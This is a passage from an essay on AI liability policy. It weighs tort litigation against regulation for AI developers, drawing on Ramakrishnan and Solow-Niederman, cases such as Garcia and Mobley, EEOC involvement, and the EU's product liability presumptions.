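Shavell's model supports combining courts and regulation, but it assumes that the two do not interfere with each other, which Ramakrishnan disputes. A developer that investigates how its model might cause harm creates documents that a plaintiff can use against it, so the threat of liability discourages it from investigating and from telling the government what it finds. This matters more for AI than for most products, because hardly anyone outside the companies can do the research. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he had decided that developers also need a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent parties checking their work.

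The objection seems right about the incentive, but it supports adding regulation, not removing liability. A company legally required to test its models cannot avoid creating the documents. Legislatures could also, as Ramakrishnan suggests, increase damages against developers that failed to look for a danger or disclose it. He doubts that this would be enough, particularly for disasters that would bankrupt the company anyway.

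Facts from lawsuits also often never reach a regulator. Courts seal documents, settlements such as the one in *Garcia* can be confidential, and attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests. Solow-Niederman recognises the problem and suggests limiting incentives to settle or to keep material secret. That would reduce what some plaintiffs receive, since companies often pay more for silence, and a family that needs the money should not have to refuse it for the sake of public policy.

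More litigation also means more conflicting answers. Courts combined the copyright suits against OpenAI, and separately the ChatGPT injury suits, to avoid the variety of rulings that Solow-Niederman wants. Her argument is stronger early on, when nobody knows the right rule and several judges can try different approaches, as Alsup and Chhabria did with market dilution. It weakens once companies need to know what the law is.

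Finally, cooperation is possible only when both sides are willing. Mobley's suit complemented the EEOC's work when the agency filed a brief supporting him in 2024. A year later, after the agency had abandoned disparate impact, the suit was a substitute for that work. Solow-Niederman would probably count this as an advantage of having private suits. But Mobley lacks the agency's investigators and its power to demand data, and he has had to litigate for every document.

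The EU's new product liability rules connect regulators' knowledge to the courts more firmly than US law does, because they presume a product is defective if it broke mandatory safety rules. The judge can then rely on the regulator's knowledge without the claimant needing an expert to reproduce it. In the United States, similar help depends on each state's law and on whether an agency has written a safety rule.
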